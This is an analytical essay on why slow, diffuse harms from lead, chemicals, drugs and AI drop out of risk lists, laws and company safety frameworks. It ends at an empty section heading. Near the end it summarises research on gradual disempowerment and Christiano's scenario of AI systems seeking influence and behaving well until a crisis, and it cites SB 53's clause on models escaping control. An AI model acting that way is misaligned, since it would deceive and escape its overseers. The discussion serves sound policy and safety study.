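Nearly all of this research concerns known hazards. Lichtenstein's 41 causes of death all had official statistics, and the participants in Slovic's studies had all heard of X-rays. The findings help explain why people give a known slow harm low priority, but they are weak evidence about why nobody imagines a harm at all. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the same biases operate where there are no statistics, as with nuclear waste, but did not test this.

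Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, with some of the main branches removed, and asked how often the cause would fall under "all other problems". People raised that figure far less than they should have to account for the missing branches, and experienced mechanics did little better. If readers of a risk list behave the same way, they will tend to overlook harms that its writers left out.

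### Problems without a deadline

Politicians also have their own reasons to put off dealing with slow harms. In the 1990s the American political scientist Michael Glantz wrote about "creeping environmental problems", such as soil erosion and shrinking lakes, in which each year looks much like the last and no year seems the obvious time to act. People have to notice the change, come to see it as a problem and then as a crisis, agree to do something, and do it. They can get stuck at any of these steps.

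One of Glantz's cases was the Aral Sea in Central Asia. From about 1960 the Soviet government diverted the rivers that fed it to irrigate cotton. The water level fell by about 20 centimetres a year in the 1960s, 50 to 60 in the 1970s and 80 to 90 in the 1980s. By then, former fishing ports were many kilometres from the shore. Soviet planners had expected the sea to shrink and measured the loss of water, but they went ahead because they thought the cotton was worth more than the fish.

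In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) apply a similar idea to politics in general. They define a creeping crisis as a threat that builds up over time, gives warning through smaller events, and endangers something a society values or depends on. Attention to it comes and goes, and the authorities never deal with it adequately. A creeping crisis lacks the moment of decision that leaders face in an ordinary crisis. Officials deal with each small incident as it occurs, the public loses interest, and the underlying threat keeps growing.

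Dutch organised crime is one example. Experts had warned for years that Dutch criminals played a major role in the world drug trade and that their money threatened public institutions, but politicians had not made the problem a priority. On 18 September 2019 Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a witness against a gang leader, was murdered outside his home in Amsterdam. The next day politicians professed to be shocked and called for a broad campaign against the gangs.

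Boin and colleagues' definition of a creeping crisis includes only threats that the authorities handle badly. It excludes slow threats that someone dealt with in time, so a collection of creeping crises cannot show how often slow threats are mishandled. They also count COVID-19, which went from the first reported cases to lockdowns across Europe in under three months. They are describing a lapse of attention, which can also happen with a fast threat.

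Even a dramatic event may not force a decision if enough people profit from delay. Gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen had been causing small earthquakes for more than two decades when the strongest, of magnitude 3.6, struck in August 2012. The mining regulator advised the government to cut extraction as far and as fast as it realistically could. The state was earning billions of euros a year from the gas, and in 2013 extraction rose instead. The field did not close permanently until 2024.

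Timing also discourages action. If a minister banned the invented pollutant that loses 2% of its stock a year, the amount in the environment would fall by only about 8% over a four-year term, but its makers and users would pay to switch from the start. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes much of the difficulty to this imbalance: people can usually foresee an innovation's benefits, which are concrete and go to particular buyers and sellers, while its harms tend to be late, diffuse and shared. It cites an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that political pressure leads officials to resolve scientific uncertainty optimistically. If nobody knows how many fish a fishery can spare, for example, officials will tend to set a high catch limit.

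### Who can sue

When a boiler explodes, the injured can sue the owner who was running it, and often an insurer has to pay. The insurer therefore has a reason to prevent the next explosion. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, built its business on this incentive by sending inspectors to the boilers it insured.

When a harm is spread thinly, often no victim has enough at stake to sue. Suppose a product does $200 of damage to each of a million people and a lawsuit costs $50,000. The total damage is $200 million, but nobody would sue over their own share.

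Claimants must also prove that the product caused their illness, usually to the standard of "more likely than not". If a product multiplies the rate of a disease by RR, the relative risk, then on the simplest assumptions the probability that it caused a particular user's illness is:

(RR − 1) / RR

The probability that a product caused a particular patient's illness passes 50% only when the relative risk is above 2, and some American courts have used that figure as a test. One of the two hypothetical products compared earlier made a rare disease 50 times as common. All five patients could win in court, because the probability in each case is 98%. The other product made a common disease 10% more common. The probability for each of its 110 patients is only 9%, so all of them would lose. The company would pay nothing, although its product had made ten of them ill, about twice as many as the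 first product did.

By 1986, lawyers had begun to take class actions (group lawsuits) for a share of the winnings, which Kates called a "remarkable innovation" in the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards*. This largely solves the cost problem, because a million claims of $200 are worth a lawyer's time, but the group still has to prove what caused the harm. Judges may also refuse to treat the claimants as a group. In 1997 the US Supreme Court threw out a settlement covering a huge class of people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposures and illnesses differed too much, and many were not ill.

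Courts and governments have found partial solutions. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken DES recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market share, because hardly any of them could find out which company had made their mothers' pills. American states pay for much of the medical care of the poor, so they could sue tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, and in 1998 most of them won a settlement of about $206 billion over 25 years. Both cases involved strong effects, and neither approach would help much with a 10% increase in a common disease.

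### The Kehoe rule

Robert Kehoe, the leaded petrol companies' medical consultant, told the 1925 conference that nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinions. He promised that the companies would stop selling it if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public. Under this position, which writers on the history of lead have called the Kehoe rule or Kehoe paradigm, a product stays on sale until somebody proves that it does harm.

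A rule that officials act only on proof of harm can work in an acute case, because five deaths in a week are proof enough. Proof of a slow harm has to come from a long study, and the rule doesn't require anyone to carry one out.

A seller may prefer not to study whether its product does slow damage. In an invented example, a product is worth $100 million to everyone together, including $40 million in profit for the seller, but has a one in five chance of doing $1 billion in slow damage. A study would settle the question, and if it found damage, sales would stop and the seller would lose its profit.

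| Rule | Cost of the study | Seller's expected profit without the study | Seller's expected profit with the study | What the seller does | Expected value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale until someone proves harm | 5 | 40 | 27 | Sells without studying | −100 |
| Off sale until the seller shows it is safe | 5 | 0 | 27 | Studies first | 75 |
| Off sale until the seller shows it is safe | 50 | 0 | −18 | Abandons the product | 0 |

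Under the Kehoe rule, the seller loses by looking for harm, since a study costs money and might end sales. Putting the burden of proof on the seller reverses that incentive. But if the study is expensive, the seller gives up on a product that would have been worth 30 to everyone even after paying for the study. Critics of precaution worry about this case, which does happen, for instance when a drug would earn too little to pay for its trials.

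A government could also pay for the study. In the first row, spending 5 would raise the expected value to everyone from −100 to 75. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol asked Congress for similar funding and did not get it.

### Duties to look

A reporting requirement is the least burdensome duty to impose, because companies only have to pass on what they already know, which is often a good deal. One company described in the National Academy of Engineering volume had an epidemiologist, 20 toxicologists and 30 industrial hygienists, probably more such specialists than most state governments had. But if a company withholds information, outsiders may not find out.

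Since 1977 American chemical companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately about any sign of a substantial risk. DuPont used a persistent chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 it found the chemical in the blood of pregnant workers and of at least one baby, and did not report it. The agency did not learn of this until 2001, when it heard from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing the company. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty without admitting liability.

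The lawsuit worked better. To settle a class action by people who lived near the plant, DuPont agreed to pay for a panel of three independent epidemiologists, who used health data from about 69,000 residents. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had agreed not to dispute in court that PFOA could cause any disease the panel linked to it, and in 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million. The residents overcame the cost of suing and much of the difficulty of proof, but they needed a determined lawyer and a pollutant with a single obvious source.

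Independent research funds take industry money without letting industry choose the questions. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, gets about half its core budget from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from makers of vehicles and engines. In 1993 a Harvard study of 8,111 adults found that the death rate in the most polluted of six American cities was 26% higher than in the least polluted. Industry groups disputed the result and demanded the data. The institute had outside statisticians reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the main finding. Kehoe's laboratory also ran on industry money, but the companies that sold the lead paid him.

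Precautionary rules change what happens when evidence is missing. Under the European chemicals law of 2007, a company cannot sell a substance in large quantities until it has registered safety data. Someone must still check the data, and in 2018 German officials reported that about a third of the files they had examined for high-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements. Assessments required before a project starts can also fall short. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that technology assessment and environmental impact assessment have rarely produced the advance knowledge they were meant to, and have often become a formality.

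Mandatory testing revealed a diffuse harm from a diabetes drug. In 2007 an analysis of old trials suggested that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone caused heart attacks, and the following year the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in heart disease and strokes. Most did so with large trials. The trial of saxagliptin, approved in 2009, covered 16,492 patients for about two years. It found no increase in heart attacks or strokes, but 3.5% of patients on the drug went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8% on a placebo, or about one extra patient in every 140. The relative risk was 1.27, too small an increase for a doctor to notice from individual patients. The result came out in 2013, four years after approval, and the agency did not add a warning to the label until 2016.

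The duty was expensive, since trials of this size can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. None of them found that a new diabetes drug raised the rate of heart attacks or strokes, the harm they were required to check for. Some unexpectedly showed that certain drugs prevented deaths from heart disease. In 2020 the agency withdrew the requirement and proposed a smaller minimum of 4,000 patient-years on the drug. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a study needs about 9,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting saxagliptin's effect on heart failure, so a company that barely met the proposed minimum would probably have missed it.

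## What AI risk lists include and leave out

People with a duty to look for harm mostly look for the harms that someone has written down. The makers of diabetes drugs, for example, looked for heart attacks because a regulator had told them to. Researchers, governments and companies have written many lists of the risks of artificial intelligence. Only some kinds of list concentrate on sudden catastrophes, such as an AI-designed plague or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, though critics often make this complaint about the lists in general.

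### Researchers' taxonomies

MIT's AI Risk Repository is a large collection of published AI risk lists. Its team extracts the risks from each list and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The first version, from August 2024, held about 770 risks from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The newest edition has 1,725 risks from 74 documents, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026).

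More than 75% of these documents discuss socioeconomic or environmental harm, up slightly from 73% in the first edition. About as many discuss the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, so sudden catastrophes do not dominate. An earlier edition, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which the team updated in 2025 to cover 65 documents, gives exact shares for each subdomain. The table shows ten subdomains, with a rough label for each.

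| Subdomain | Kind of harm | Share of documents | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Catastrophe | 57% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Catastrophe | 48% | 7% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | Catastrophe | 25% | 4% |
| Concentration of power | Slow | 41% | 4% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Slow | 41% | 3% |
| Environmental harm | Slow | 38% | 4% |
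| Devaluation of human effort | Slow | 35% | 2% |
| Loss of human agency | Slow | 33% | 3% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Slow | 32% | 4% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | Slow | 16% | 1% |

In this classification, slow harms make up about 21% of the listed risks and catastrophes about 16%. Someone else might label a few rows differently, since overreliance can also cause a sudden accident, but catastrophes would dominate only if many rows were relabelled. Unfair discrimination, which usually harms many people a little at a time, is the most widely listed subdomain, appearing in 63% of documents.

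Weapons and mass harm still appear in more documents than any single slow harm in the table. Slow harms lead only when added together, and a document that mentions one often leaves out the rest. The average document in the newest edition covers 8 of the 24 subdomains.

These figures probably overstate how much attention researchers give to societal harms. Slattery's team included only documents that classify AI risks in general, so a paper on biological weapons alone would have been excluded. People trying to classify every risk are likely to include a heading for the economy. The repository also records whether a risk appears, without estimating its likelihood or severity, so a sentence about inequality counts as much as a chapter on it.

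Some researchers have focused on society-wide harm. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes a review that began with 1,781 documents and produced 13 categories of risk, including structural discrimination and environmental harm as well as loss of control over AI.

Expert assessments for governments can be narrower. The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2025 edition discussed six systemic risks: effects on jobs, a widening gap between countries in AI research, dependence on a few companies, environmental damage, loss of privacy and breaches of copyright. The 2026 edition has only two, effects on labour markets and risks to human autonomy. It is limited to risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, which kept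 the task manageable but removed environmental damage and dependence on a few companies from the list. The section on autonomy is new, though, and covers the Polish study of doctors who, after they had started using AI, found fewer bowel growths when working without it.

### Governance documents

The MIT team has also worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, to find out which risks governments write about. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) covers more than 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other official texts. A language model rated how well each text covered the repository's 24 subdomains.

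According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the most widely covered risks were security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, risks from many AI systems interacting, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm. Three of these five are slow harms that at least a third of the academic documents had mentioned.

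Catastrophes are not among the five most covered risks either. Most of the five are faults in an AI system that a company could be told to fix. Officials also have decades of experience regulating privacy and computer security, but little regulating the devaluation of human effort. The MIT team similarly suggests that coverage follows the legal tools and concepts regulators already have.

The mapping is a rough guide. Most of the texts are American, most of those are federal, and many are proposals that never became law. The language model tended to count a risk as covered whenever a text mentioned governance. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned readers to ignore the high score for "governance failure" because the model had misinterpreted the term.

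Existing laws may also cover harms that AI documents leave out. Energy regulators deal with power stations that supply data centres, and competition authorities deal with monopolies, usually without mentioning AI. Environmental harm could therefore score low partly because other laws already cover it. This explanation is weaker for the devaluation of human effort, which no established regulator is responsible for preventing.

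*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a forum post, scored 21 laws and policies against 29 kinds of risk. A zero meant the text did not address the risk, and a three meant it contained rules and ways to enforce them. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero. These are one person's judgements, but they show a similar pattern to the language model's ratings of a much larger set.

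### Incident databases

Taxonomies list harms that people think could happen, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive built mostly from news reports, lists harms that people have reported. Simon Mylius, who also works on the governance mapping, used a language model to sort 988 of the database's incidents into the MIT repository's seven domains. The table compares these incidents with the risks in the repository's 2025 edition.

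| Domain | Share of listed risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm | 26% | 4% |

The database gives counts only for the five largest domains, which total 948 incidents. If each incident belongs to one domain, the other two domains have 40. Those two contain most of the slow harms, and they make up about a quarter of the risks people list but only about 4% of the incidents people report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers 2015 to 2025, shows no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year.

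Sorting errors could explain some of this difference. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts classified the same ten incidents and reached only "fair" agreement on how severe the harms were. Models sorted incidents into domains about as consistently as the two experts did, but a sample of ten is too small to rule out large errors. Even so, such errors seem unlikely to explain a drop from a quarter to a twenty-fifth.

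The gap comes mainly from what counts as an incident. The database's editors define one as a harm or near-harm "event" in which an AI system is implicated. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), they try to limit submissions to discrete incidents, though they sometimes group closely related ones. A chatbot's false legal citation reported in a newspaper fits easily because it has a date, a place and a named lawyer.

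An incident database records only harmed people whose cases someone reported, so the widening employment gap for young American workers in AI-exposed jobs does not fit in one. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer beginners. The people who would have been hired do not know it, and no single firm's decision caused the gap. Measuring a trend also requires comparing rates. To calculate a rate, one needs the total number of people as well as the number harmed, and the database does not record that total.

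When a slow harm does enter the database, it is usually because someone has accused a particular company. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. Only five were economic harms, including allegations about petrol-pricing software, a hiring tool that scored job applicants in secret, and an AI-assisted round of layoffs at Meta. The Meta layoffs can be an entry because they happened at one firm, but a fall in entry-level jobs across thousands of firms would not be.

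Counting incidents over time does not produce a reliable trend. Atherton warns that the groupings are editorial and do not measure how often harms occurred. The batch includes a cluster of political deepfakes from Kosovo, which he found by searching the local press for older cases. A chart of incidents per month would show a surge caused mostly by his search.

Other researchers who use the databases have noticed the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on chatbots, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems rarely produce a reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to American financial regulators, adds that relying on the media overrepresents large English-speaking companies.

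Incident databases therefore favour discrete harms, but most of the harms they record are far from catastrophic. The largest subdomain is AI that fails to work reliably, with 253 incidents, followed by scams and targeted manipulation, with 193. A typical entry might describe a pensioner who lost her savings to a scam that used a faked video of a politician.

Users' accounts can reveal harms that the news misses. In 2022 Linnea Laestadius and colleagues published a study of 582 Reddit posts by people who used Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. Some had become emotionally dependent on it and felt obliged to look after its supposed needs. In 2025 Renwen Zhang and colleagues sorted 35,390 excerpts of conversations with the chatbot, taken from the same forum. They found six kinds of harmful behaviour, including harassment and encouraging self-harm, but dependence was not one of them. An excerpt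 can capture an abusive message but not dependence, which shows only when someone describes months of use. People who post on a Replika forum are not typical of chatbot users, and they can report only the changes they notice in themselves.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers the developers of the most powerful AI models. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that phrase largely decides what the framework has to cover. In the text held in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two results: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also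 involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

To be included, a slow harm would have to occur in a single incident and involve conduct on the list. If chatbots raised the suicide rate by a tenth, the extra deaths would be separate incidents, like the injuries from the invented product that hurt one user at a time. The deaths would still be excluded without the single-incident condition, because the chatbots would not have built a weapon, committed a listed crime or escaped anyone's control.

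Whether the law covers fraud is less clear, because theft by deception is on the list. If an AI agent acting alone tricked 200,000 people out of $6,000 each, the losses would total $1.2 billion. The law would cover the risk if a court treated the campaign as one incident, but not if it counted 200,000 separate thefts. Scams are among the most common harms in the incident databases, so a court could well have to decide this.

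Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Some of these require only one death or injury, for instance when a developer loses control of a model, but they are also single events of a few specified kinds. From 2027 the Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the three definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. This requirement does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

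New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes the original 2025 bill, which aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments to align the law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version uses California's term "catastrophic risk" and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

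California's legislators have given slow harm some attention. SB 243, a separate law from autumn 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, the companies must also tell the state each year how many users they referred to crisis services. These annual counts could show a trend, although a rise might mean only that the companies had become better at spotting people in distress.

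*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies the gap in SB 53 as the lack of a rule for adding incidents together. It describes an episode in which people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the millions of images together rate 4 or 5. European Union financial regulation already has such a rule for banks, which must add up computer failures that share a root cause, so several minor failures can count as a major one.

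Such a rule would help with harms made up of many small incidents, such as deepfakes and scams, but not with the shortage of entry-level jobs, where there are no small incidents to add up.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly than California defines catastrophic risk. The EU definition covers effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole" that can spread at scale, and it does not require a single incident. In July 2025 independent experts finished a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the act.

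The code names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers

Signatories must then consider whether their models pose other systemic risks. An appendix suggests examples, including risks to public mental health, the environment, economic security and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power. Slow harms therefore appear in the European code, but each company decides whether any of them is serious enough to assess in full.

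The code also describes features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. One is high velocity, when harm arrives faster than people can respond, which favours sudden harms. Two others, that the harm compounds and that it is hard to reverse, would apply to many slow ones. A company could use these criteria to argue for including the loss of human skills, or cite the shorter list of four risks to leave it out.

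### What AI companies track

The largest AI companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks before any law required them to. In these frameworks, a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and says what it will do if a model has them. Persuasion is the closest they have come to including a societal harm, and companies have moved in opposite directions on it.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models acting on their own. When OpenAI rated GPT-4o in August 2024, only persuasion reached "medium". In April 2025 the company replaced the framework with one that tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself. The new framework no longer tracked persuasion, which OpenAI said it would deal with through its rules for how models behave, limits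 on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI's own framework no longer requires it to assess manipulation, but it still has to do so for the EU because it has signed the European code.

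Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Unlike SB 53, it does not require this harm to come from a single incident.

These criteria do not exclude slow harm outright. A committee applying them to leaded petrol in 1925 would have found the danger plausible, since Henderson and Hamilton had both described how it could happen. The danger was also new and would turn out to be severe. The last criterion requires harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable, and the damage to children's brains was irremediable. The committee would still have rejected the risk because nobody could yet measure it.

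Slow harms from AI are particularly hard to measure. OpenAI's framework calls for tests of what a model can do that closely track how much harm it could cause. A tester can ask a model for help with a virus and grade the answer before release. No comparable test would show whether two years of using the model will make doctors worse at finding bowel growths, because that depends on how hospitals use it.

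Other American companies' frameworks concentrate on similar dangers. Anthropic's policy has focused on chemical and biological weapons and on AI that automates AI research, while Meta's 2025 framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, covers systemic risks as well as misuse, loss of control and accidents.

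A company can also monitor slow harms outside its risk framework, as OpenAI did when it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. But a poor score on such a test commits OpenAI to less than crossing a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which can delay a release.

### What companies publish about social impact

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) looked at what developers disclose about everyday harms. They scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers, from 0 to 3 for detail on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

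The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. The researchers found outside work by searching for evaluations of each subject and keeping only peer-reviewed ones. A paper about bias will describe its tests for bias in detail, while a developer's report covers the whole model and may have a paragraph on each subject or none. A fairer comparison would use developers' own papers on bias, although many companies might have none.

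The trend over time is more worrying because it compares developers' reporting with that of earlier developers. Developers have been reporting less about environmental impact and bias. Outsiders can test a finished model for bias, but only the developer knows how much electricity it used or what it paid data labellers. In ten interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped to sell the product or the law required them.

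Even this study of social impact leaves out most slow harms. Reuel and colleagues took their seven subjects from a longer scheme that also includes effects on people and society, such as trust, inequality and concentration of authority. They kept what a developer can control and assess before release, and left out these effects because they depend on how people use a model. That was sensible for judging developers' reports, but a company could score 3 on every subject without having examined its effect on inequality.

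### Where slow harms drop out

The table traces five harms from the academic lists to the lists that require someone to act. The percentages come from the 2025 edition of the MIT repository.

| Harm | Academic documents that mention it | California's SB 53 | EU code | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | Covered | Must assess | OpenAI and Google |
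| Disinformation, surveillance and mass influence | 51% | Not covered | Must assess manipulation | Google; OpenAI until 2025 |
| Concentration of power | 41% | Not covered | Suggested | Neither |
| Environmental harm | 38% | Not covered | Suggested | Neither |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | Not covered | Not named | Neither |

Academic lists of AI risks include slow harms, which researchers have described many times. These harms drop out when someone turns a long list into a short one that imposes duties. The people who write the short lists apply tests that sudden harms pass more easily, such as whether the harm comes from one incident or whether a company can measure the danger before release.

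The repository holds only harms that people have thought of, so this table cannot show how many slow harms nobody has imagined. Some recent additions suggest that the repository is incomplete. Harms from many AI systems interacting appear in only 7% of its newest set of documents, and a decade ago they would have appeared in almost none.

The slow harms that remain on the academic lists are then missed in measurement, and these failures reinforce each other. The MIT tracker's charts have already appeared in the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine. A policymaker who sees three socioeconomic incidents a year beside dozens of scams may reasonably decide to deal with scams first. That decision would rest on a record that could not have shown a large socioeconomic harm even if one had occurred.

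Some of the missing measurements already exist, but the people who hold them seldom write AI risk lists. Payroll firms know how many beginners employers hire, electricity companies know how much power data centres use, and hospitals can count what their doctors find without AI. An incident database could link to such figures without classifying them as incidents. Its editors would still have to choose which figures to follow, and they could start with the subdomains in the MIT repository that have almost no incidents.

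## Whether AI risk lists should give slow harms more weight

A slow harm can belong on a risk list simply because it hurts many people. Some researchers also argue that the slow harms of AI could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover and thrive. If they are right, the short lists that impose duties omit one route to the outcome their writers most want to prevent.

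### Two routes to catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 definition of "catastrophe" as "a single decisive event", which excludes a series of events whose total effect is bad. Anyone who adopts this definition rules out slow catastrophes before looking at the evidence. Ord could reply that a slow decline also has a decisive moment, the point after which recovery is impossible. But people living through that moment might not notice it, and someone listing dramatic events would probably miss it too.

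The conventional view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is that an AI system far more capable than people causes an abrupt disaster. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them and destroys humanity in the process. Her alternative, accumulative AI risk, is that many smaller AI-caused disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

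She takes her model from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance, such as a faulty trading program, hits one part of society. Its effects spread through the links between the economy, politics and the armed forces, and some reinforce themselves. For example, a government that watches its citizens more closely may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance. Each round leaves society less able to absorb the next disturbance, until even a small one is enough to make it collapse.

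Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments spy on everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that nobody trusts cannot restore order or stop regional conflicts from growing into larger wars.

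This sequence of events is possible, but it doesn't show how much the slow harms contributed. A blackout on three continents would be a disaster in a healthy society too, and cyberattacks on power grids are already on the short lists. Kasirzadeh would need to show that a healthy society would recover from the same attack. She offers no estimate of this and recommends computer simulations.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the estimate matters. Suppose that a shock large enough to destroy a healthy society comes once in 1,000 years on average, and that shocks at least half as large are four times as common. If slow harms halve the largest shock that society can survive, the risk of its destruction rises fourfold.

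| | Fatal shocks per 1,000 years, healthy society | Fatal shocks per 1,000 years, weakened society |
|---|---|---|
| No prevention | 1 | 4 |
| Half of all shocks prevented | 0.5 | 2 |

Preventing half of all shocks avoids 0.5 fatal ones in the healthy society and 2 in the weakened one. So if Kasirzadeh is right about slow harms, preventing sudden disasters also becomes more valuable. Repairing the weakened society would help even more, avoiding 3 fatal shocks. But if slow harms reduced the largest shock a society can survive by only 5%, the risk of a fatal shock would rise by about 11%. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

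One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her point about how fast trouble spreads but is poor evidence for irreversible collapse, since most economies recovered within a few years. She answers a second objection, that nobody could track so many interacting harms, by saying that the world really is that complicated. That is a good reason to monitor it but doesn't show that monitoring would work.

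### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could gradually lose power to AI without any triggering event. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because these institutions can't run without human work. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate people and grant them rights, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

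If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, there is less pressure to look after people. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and countries that hold back fall behind their rivals. This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, even if each does exactly what its owner asks. People might end up comfortable but without influence, or AI companies might outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford to live.

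Voters could respond to lost jobs by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the state for income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Chin models a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and can't afford to survive, and suggests that much of the prevention would mean meeting their needs. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, this would prevent poverty but could make people easier for the state to ignore.

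Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning helps people pursue what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, much more than it helps them pursue what they actually want, such as safety. As machines take over more decisions, the statistics may look good while people lose the ability to steer society. He also worried that some systems would come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well only until a crisis let them stop. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly machines, would oppose reversing them.

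Carl Shulman, another researcher, was an early critic of Christiano's post and doubted that the slow stage could last. He argued that if people still had AI systems that mostly did what they wanted, they would use them to repair the damage. If they no longer had such systems, they would soon lose nearly all control, including control of the armies. Christiano agreed that the slow stage might look brief to an onlooker, but said he had concentrated on it because it was the last period in which people could still act. On this view, the slow loss and the sudden takeover are stages of one process, and a list that includes only the takeover misses the earlier stage, when action is still possible.

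### Testing for irreversible loss

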